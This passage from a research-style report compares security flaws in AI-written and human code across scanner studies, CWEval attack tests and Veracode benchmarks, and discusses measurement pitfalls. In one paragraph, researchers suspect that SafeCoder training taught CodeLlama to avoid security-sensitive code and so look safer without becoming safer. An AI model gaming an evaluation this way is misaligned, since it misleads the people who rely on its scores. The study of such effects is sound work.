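More importantly, the two studies scanned code at different stages. The Semgrep study scanned each model's answers with only some automatic tidying. Mao and colleagues scanned code that developers had chosen to keep, often after correcting it or asking the tool to try again. If developers reject the answers with obvious command injection, the remaining code will look better than the model's raw output.

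The Semgrep study also compares those raw answers with finished human code. The human-written Python and Java functions come from popular projects and have written descriptions, so they are probably better than average, and other people may have reviewed them. Mao and colleagues compare only code that projects accepted, whether AI or humans wrote it. Their comparison is the better guide to the code that ends up in software, while the Semgrep study is closer to what happens when someone uses a model's first answer without reading it.

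### How much do the old models matter?

The Semgrep researchers also gave gpt-oss 1,000 of the Python tasks and 1,000 of the Java tasks. In both languages, fewer of its functions had security alerts than gpt-3.5-turbo's did. This suggests that the age of the models accounts for some of the gap. It also complicates the comparison between languages, since OpenAI's results in C come from the newer model. However, the researchers used the same DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen models in all three languages, and C was also the only language in which those models' code had fewer serious alerts than human code.

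Improta and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 harder tasks.

| Functions with a security alert | People | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| All | 22.7% | 30.2% |

Claude's Python and Java functions were nearly as long as the human-written ones, so it did not leave things out as the older models did. The gap in alerts between Claude's code and human code is clearly too large to be chance only in Python. The scanner flagged command injection 26 times in Claude's Python code and 8 times in the human code. This weakness also stood out in gpt-3.5-turbo's code.

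The choice of tasks probably makes Claude look worse. The researchers chose only tasks on which at least two of the older models had three or more problems each, including at least one type in common. This favours people, at least if newer models find the same tasks difficult. The Copilot study based on Big-Vul had the opposite bias, because Asare and colleagues chose places where people had failed. On most of the tasks, Claude had at least one problem of the type that the older models shared. Some of the old weaknesses therefore remain, but the results are a poor estimate of how Claude compares with people on ordinary work.

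Mistakes in identifying AI code are a less likely explanation for the disagreement. The Semgrep researchers generated the AI code themselves, so its origin is certain. Mao and colleagues identified AI code from comments, and when they checked 100 of the functions by hand, 87 were AI-written. If the other 13% had the same alert rate as human code, the measured gap between AI and human code would be 13% too small, but it would still correctly show which had the higher alert rate.

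A bigger concern is who writes such comments. Students may add them because their course requires it, and careful developers may add them to warn colleagues. Signatures in the commit history identify the tool more reliably. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of the commits in their study and confirmed all 99 still available, although people may have edited some of the lines.

The two studies also used different scanners. Scanning both sets of code with both tools would show how much the scanners' rules contribute to the difference in alerts. To measure the effect of developers' choices, researchers would need to compare a model's first answers with the versions people eventually kept.

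### When false alerts cancel out

Improta and colleagues accept that some of their alerts are false, but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison because the same rules apply to every author. The argument depends on two shares:

real flaws = alerts × share of alerts that are real ÷ share of real flaws that the scanner finds

If the share of alerts that are real and the share of flaws the scanner misses are the same for AI and human code, they cancel out when the AI total is divided by the human total. Otherwise they can change the result considerably. In Python, ChatGPT's code had 40,035 alerts and human code had 25,678. If 60% of the human alerts were real but only 40% of ChatGPT's, and the scanner missed the same share of flaws in each, the two would have almost the same number of correctly flagged flaws, about 15,400 in the human code and 16,000 in ChatGPT's.

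In this study, Semgrep probably flags the model's code more often than equally risky human code. Suppose a function's description is "run a Git command and return the output". The project may already have a function for running commands, which the programmer can call without triggering an alert. The model has no information about that function, so its code has to run the command directly, perhaps using Python's `subprocess` module with the option `shell=True`, which scanners commonly flag. Both versions may be equally risky, but only the model's gets an alert. This could account for some of ChatGPT's excess of command injection alerts, though nobody has measured how much.

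The path traversal alerts in Java suggest a similar problem. Semgrep flagged 2,886 cases in ChatGPT's code and 3,738 in DeepSeek-Coder's, but only 14 in human code and 4 in Qwen's. The rule probably matches one particular way of opening files that Qwen and human programmers rarely use. All three models worked from the same descriptions, and Qwen's overall alert rate in Java is twice that of human code, so Qwen is unlikely to handle file names hundreds of times more safely than the other two.

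The researchers reviewed a random sample of alerts and found no rule that was consistently wrong, but they didn't estimate the share of real alerts for each author. Liu and colleagues judged 85.9% of the alerts in a sample to be real. Most of their alerts concern code quality, however, and confirming that a variable is unused is much easier than confirming that an attacker can reach a file. Running the program and attacking it would show whether a given alert is real, but that isn't practical for hundreds of thousands of separate functions.

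### What a matched control adds, and what it misses

A weakness profile made from CVE records depends on who looked for flaws, which ones they reported and how analysts labelled them. These factors don't affect a comparison of scanner alerts in matched human and AI code, because the scanner applies the same rules to both. The number of lines or functions in matched code is also known, so the comparison can give a rate of alerts per line or function, while a CVE profile can't give a rate.

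However, scanners can't detect some important weaknesses. To detect a missing permission check, a scanner needs information about who is supposed to see a page, which the code often doesn't contain. Incorrect authorisation (CWE-863) was the third most common weakness in GitHub's 2025 advisories, so CVE records cover a kind of mistake that both of these comparisons could largely miss. AI-written code could match human-written code on scanner alerts and still handle permissions much worse.

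Matching also removes some differences that may matter. Like any standardisation by language, it ignores the benefit of choosing Rust over C. Matching by length can also hide an effect. If an assistant needs 10 lines for a job that takes a person 20, Mao and colleagues would compare its function with 10 lines of human code that do a smaller job. The human code comes from the same part of the project but may have a different purpose. If developers ask AI for login pages and write the simple helper functions themselves, the AI code will face more security risks than its match.

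The requirement for older human code affects which projects the comparison can include more than any other requirement. Liu and colleagues used no human baseline because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Mao and colleagues reduced the risk of counting AI code as human by using code from before a project's first marked AI commit, but a project that used AI from the start has no such code. They found no match for 14% of the AI-written functions and 24% of the AI-written files, and left them out. New projects built almost entirely with AI are probably overrepresented among these, and their developers are the least likely to have read the code before keeping it.

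## Attack tests of the same weakness in several languages

Comparing scanner alerts requires suitable human code and equal false alarm rates for human and AI code. Attack tests require neither. Researchers give several models the same programming tasks and count the working programs that the attack succeeds against. They don't need to know how often people made the same mistakes, because a program passes only if it works and resists the attack.

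### How a CWEval task works

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents 119 tasks of this kind, covering 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. For each task, the model gets the start of a file and writes the rest of a function. The start of the file contains the libraries the model may use, the function's name and inputs, and a comment describing what the function should do. The comment may mention that some of the data comes from a user, but it never mentions security.

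CWEval runs a functional test on the result, which checks the answers to ordinary inputs, and a security test, which supplies an input that should trigger the weakness. For SQL injection, the security test checks whether the attack has altered the data. For attacks that make a program run for a very long time, it sets a time limit. For out-of-bounds reads in C, it uses AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory access while a program runs.

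In one task, a function must check a user-supplied web address before redirecting a visitor to it. CodeQL's rule for inadequate checks looks for a few specific ways of checking an address, such as Python's `startswith` and `endswith`. Peng and colleagues show two insecure versions that the rule misses because they are written slightly differently, and a secure version that it flags. The result of an attack test depends only on which addresses the function accepts, not on how the code is written.

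Each task also has at least two reference solutions. One passes both the functional test and the security test, which shows that a secure solution exists. Another passes the functional test but fails the security test, which shows that the attack works and that a programmer could accept the insecure version without noticing the flaw.

Most tasks use few outside libraries so that Peng and colleagues could translate the tasks between languages. A language model did the first translation and people corrected it. Some tasks exist only in certain languages, including 11 memory-safety tasks in C.

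### The conditional vulnerability rate

A function that does nothing is perfectly secure, so a fair score has to exclude programs that don't work. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, introduced a measure that does this for CWEval:

conditional vulnerability rate = (*p* − *b*) ÷ *p*

Here *p* is the number of programs that pass the functional test, and *b* is the number that pass both tests. If a model writes 100 programs, and 80 work but only 60 of those withstand the attack, the rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. For a group of tasks, such as all those for one CWE in one language, the analyst totals *p* and *b* separately across the tasks before dividing. If no program works, the rate is undefined.

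The same researchers also measure a "gap", the share of all programs that work but are insecure, which is 20% in this example. The two measures can give different impressions of the same model family, as they do for Google's main models.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 69% | 94% |
| Programs that work but are insecure | 31% | 28% |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 45% | 30% |

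The gap barely changed because the newer model writes many more working programs, and some of the extra ones are insecure. But a working program from the newer model is about a third less likely to be insecure.

The rate can also reveal a false improvement. The SafeCoder training method had seemed to make a small model, CodeLlama, much more secure without making it worse at programming, but earlier researchers had measured the two abilities on separate sets of tasks. On CWEval, the share of CodeLlama's programs that worked fell from 31% to 15% after the training, while its conditional vulnerability rate fell only from 55% to 52%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code instead of learning to write it safely.

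### C does worst, but not because of memory errors

The largest study to use these tasks, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026), tested 32 models from seven companies, the newest from August 2026. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800 programs.

C had the highest average conditional vulnerability rate, followed by Go and C++, and then by JavaScript and Python. C was the worst language for 27 of the 32 models. It was still the worst when Santos de Moura and colleagues counted only the 15 CWEs that have tasks in all five languages, so a different mix of weaknesses doesn't explain the result.

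Memory errors don't explain it either. The study counts the 11 memory-safety tasks separately, and every model had a lower rate on them than on the ordinary tasks in any language. The models did worst in C on weaknesses such as path traversal and cross-site scripting. In Python and Go, a single function call neutralises text before it goes into a web page. In C, the model has to write that function itself, and many programs instead joined the user's name to the page unchanged with `strcat`. Gemini 3.7 Flash made this mistake in all of its working C programs but almost never in Python or Go.

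A C profile made from vulnerability records would not predict this result, because people rarely build web pages in C. CWEval gives models the same chance to make the mistake in every language, so its results are more useful than the profile when an assistant is writing a web page in C for a router's settings, and less useful when the assistant is writing a device driver.

The memory results are probably too favourable to the models. Memory errors in real projects often arise because one part of a program frees or resizes something that another part still uses, and a short, separate function has few places where that can happen. The path traversal results, though, may be too harsh. The C and C++ versions of a task about unpacking an archive include an example that doesn't check file paths, and the models copied it. The Go version has no such example, and most of the Go programs included a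 check.

### How library defaults affect the risk

The conditional vulnerability rate for unsafe deserialisation was 0.80 in Python and 0.00 in JavaScript, although the same models wrote the programs in both languages. The tasks involve reading YAML, a text format often used for settings files. The Python library PyYAML has a safe loader and an unsafe one that can create arbitrary objects from the file. The Python task imports the unsafe loader, and every program that used it with `yaml.load` failed the attack test. About one program in five called `yaml.safe_load` instead, and all of those passed. The JavaScript library is safe by default, so the programs needed no special precaution.

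A library default also explains the results for checking digital signatures (CWE-347). The rate was 0.73 in Go and 0.71 in C, but 0.04 in Python. Many websites give users a signed token when they log in, and the program that checks the token should accept only the signing method the site uses. Python's library reads a token only if the programmer names a method, so nearly all the Python programs named one. The insecure programs in C, Go and JavaScript checked the signature with the secret key but accepted any method from the same family. An attacker would normally still need the key to forge a token, so this failure may be less serious than the rates make it seem.

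Python does better than JavaScript in some tests and worse in others. In eval injection (CWE-95), a program runs a user's text as code, for instance to work out a sum the user typed. Python's standard library includes a tool that parses an expression without running it, and most of the Python programs used it. JavaScript has no built-in equivalent, so most of the JavaScript programs ran the text directly.

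These differences make a single rate per CWE misleading. Combining equal numbers of working Python and JavaScript programs from the YAML tasks gives a rate of 0.40 for unsafe deserialisation. At that rate, an analyst would expect 40 failures per 100 working programs in either language, but would find 80 in Python and none in JavaScript. The same model would therefore appear unusually dangerous if it wrote mostly Python and unusually safe if it wrote mostly JavaScript.

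Using a separate rate for each language would fix this example, and the security advisories also list far more unsafe deserialisation in Python packages than in npm packages. But 0.80 is hardly a rate for Python in general, because it comes from one library in a file that had already imported the unsafe loader. If the file had imported the safe loader, the rate would probably have been close to zero. A baseline for this weakness therefore has to match the library as well as the language.

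Cannavale and colleagues tested 12 GPT, Claude and Llama models on the same tasks and concluded that programming language was not a major factor. They compared one overall figure per language, which can hide large differences between weaknesses. For example, Python's poor result for unsafe deserialisation and JavaScript's for eval injection partly cancel out in the overall figures.

The rates also change from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest main model in the October study, had a rate of zero for cross-site scripting, while Qwen's models were insecure almost every time. Newer models can do worse than older ones. In one task, a function searches a text for a pattern that the user supplies. Earlier models wrote code that looked for the exact characters. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the pattern as a regular expression, a small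 search language. Some regular expressions take extremely long to process, and an attacker can use one to tie up the server (CWE-400). A weakness profile of AI-written code would therefore need updating with each new model, even if the human baseline stayed the same.

### Two common failures that are rare in the records

Two weaknesses had rates near the maximum in every language and almost every model. In log injection (CWE-117), a program copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add a fake entry, such as a successful login by somebody else. In response splitting (CWE-113), line breaks in a user's text get into the headers that a website sends with each page, so an attacker can add headers or replace the page.

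Removing line breaks from the input fixes both response splitting and log injection. More than half of GPT-5's working programs were secure against response splitting, so models can do this. But that result was an exception, and the newest OpenAI models lost part of the gain. Cannavale and colleagues, who included the Claude models that Santos de Moura and colleagues left out, also found failure rates near 100% for log injection throughout.

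Neither weakness is among the 30 most reported in the advisories from nine package ecosystems, so each has less than one thirty-first of the labels (about 3%), and probably much less. If an assistant wrote log injection flaws throughout a project, a baseline made from these records would predict hardly any. The observed-to-expected ratio would be very high, and it would be unclear whether the assistant or the baseline was the cause.

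The records may leave out many real mistakes. A forged log entry doesn't crash the program or show anyone a private page, so neither fuzzing nor an ordinary user is likely to reveal the flaw. Analysts may also choose a broader label, such as CWE-116, which covers any failure to encode or escape output properly.

The other possibility is that these mistakes rarely matter. Someone who can forge a log entry may be able to mislead an investigator, but usually can't steal data or run commands. Response splitting is more serious, but many web frameworks prevent it. Django, for instance, rejects headers that contain a line break. CWEval's tasks avoid outside libraries where possible, which removes protections a real website would have.

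The second explanation seems better for response splitting, because programmers mostly set headers through a framework and have few chances to make the mistake. It is harder to apply to log injection, because almost every server program keeps a log and much of the logged data comes from users. Log injection is probably common in human-written code too, but people seldom report it because the consequences are usually minor. Researchers could check this by running the same attack on a sample of popular projects and asking the maintainers which flaws they would treat as vulnerabilities.

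### Veracode's tests in four languages

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has run a series of tests that includes Java, which CWEval doesn't cover. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. They cover four weaknesses: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak cryptography. Each combination of language and weakness has five tasks, and the instructions don't mention security.

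Veracode's test covers the same four weaknesses in equal numbers in every language, so a different weakness mix can't explain a difference between languages. But Veracode checks the programs with its own scanner instead of attacking them, so its results have the same problems with missed flaws and false alarms as other scanner results. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test of Copilot's code in which the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the programs, while people who read the same code found it in 74%.

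The table shows the share of tasks that models passed in three rounds of testing. The first-round figures come from Veracode's July 2025 announcement. The 2026 averages and best scores come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) and its October announcement (2026). The 2026 figures by language come from eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* and Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026).

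| | July 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| Best model | not given | 68% (GPT-5.5) | 73% (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol) |
| Java | under 30% | 30% | 31% |
| Other languages | 55% to 62% | 63% (Python) | 57% to 64% |

Java did by far the worst each time, and Veracode gives no firm explanation. The weakest models in October passed between 44% and 50% of the tasks.

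The best score rose from 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November (Veracode, 2025) to 73% the following October. This is a gain of about one task, since each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 percentage points. Veracode presents the 73% as a record but gives the previous high as 68%, not 72%. The average has risen more, but some of that increase may come from testing different models, because October's round had 18 and July's had 11.

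Vonk also noticed that October's figures are inconsistent. The 18 models' scores average 62.1%, as reported, but the scores for the four languages average 52.9% and those for the four weaknesses average 50.4%. Vonk suggests that some categories may have more tasks than others. But if Veracode still uses five tasks for each combination of language and weakness, all three averages should be equal.

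July's figures have the same problem. Large models averaged 53%, and medium and small models averaged 51% each, so no combination of them could average 56%. The breakdowns probably include older models from earlier rounds. If so, they understate how well the newest models do, and the 31% for Java may be too low for a current model.

The results by weakness are much further apart than the results by language.

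| Weakness | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Veracode's low score for log injection agrees with the results of CWEval's attacks, so it isn't just due to Veracode's scanner rules. The agreement is weaker for cross-site scripting. Several of the newest models in CWEval did well on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were always secure. Veracode's average may be lower because it includes weaker models, or because its scanner doesn't recognise some safe ways of neutralising text.

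These scores shouldn't be turned into a weakness profile, because Veracode gave each weakness the same number of tasks regardless of how often programmers face each kind of task. October's pass rates imply that log injection makes up 44% of the failures and SQL injection 8%, but those shares depend on that equal split of tasks.

Veracode's commercial interest affects its advice more than its numbers. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanner is better than a top model without a scanner. That may be true, but Veracode benefits from this conclusion and also wrote both the tasks and the scanner used to mark them.

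### What small, chosen tasks can measure

Like the early Copilot tests, CWEval and Veracode's tests use tasks that make a particular mistake likely, so their failure rates don't apply to an assistant's everyday code. Many CWEs in CWEval have only one or two tasks. A model writes 100 programs for each task, which is enough to measure its failure rate on that task precisely. But that rate is weak evidence of how the model would handle another task with the same weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore treat their results for each CWE as observations about these tasks, not about the weakness in general.

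Small changes to the instructions can also change the results. When Peng and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, Claude 3.5 Haiku's conditional vulnerability rate fell from 41% to 34%, although slightly fewer of its programs worked. The October study left this sentence out because people often don't ask for secure code. Its rates may therefore be too high for developers who do.

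CWEval has been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen its tasks during training. This could exaggerate their improvement over older models, but it can't explain why they still fail at log injection.

A passed security test is also weaker evidence than a failed one, because it shows only that the program withstood the inputs the researchers tried.

CWEval has no human score, so it can't show whether models are worse than people. The secure reference solutions can't serve as a human baseline, because the people who wrote them knew which weakness each task was testing. Programmers given the YAML task without that hint would, like the models, find the unsafe loader already imported, and many would presumably use it.

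A test without a human score can still help someone choose between models or decide which code to review first. A team whose C code produces web pages can use the finding that models often fail to neutralise text in C, even if people do no better.

Testing single functions shows that the model caused a failure, but it leaves out the rest of the project, which could make the code safer or more dangerous. A project may already have a function that cleans log entries, or it may pass a user's text through several functions before logging it. BaxBench, another benchmark, asks models for complete server applications and attacks those that work. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, the attacks succeed against around half of the working applications. This figure isn't comparable with the rate for single functions, because a whole application gives an attacker more places to try.
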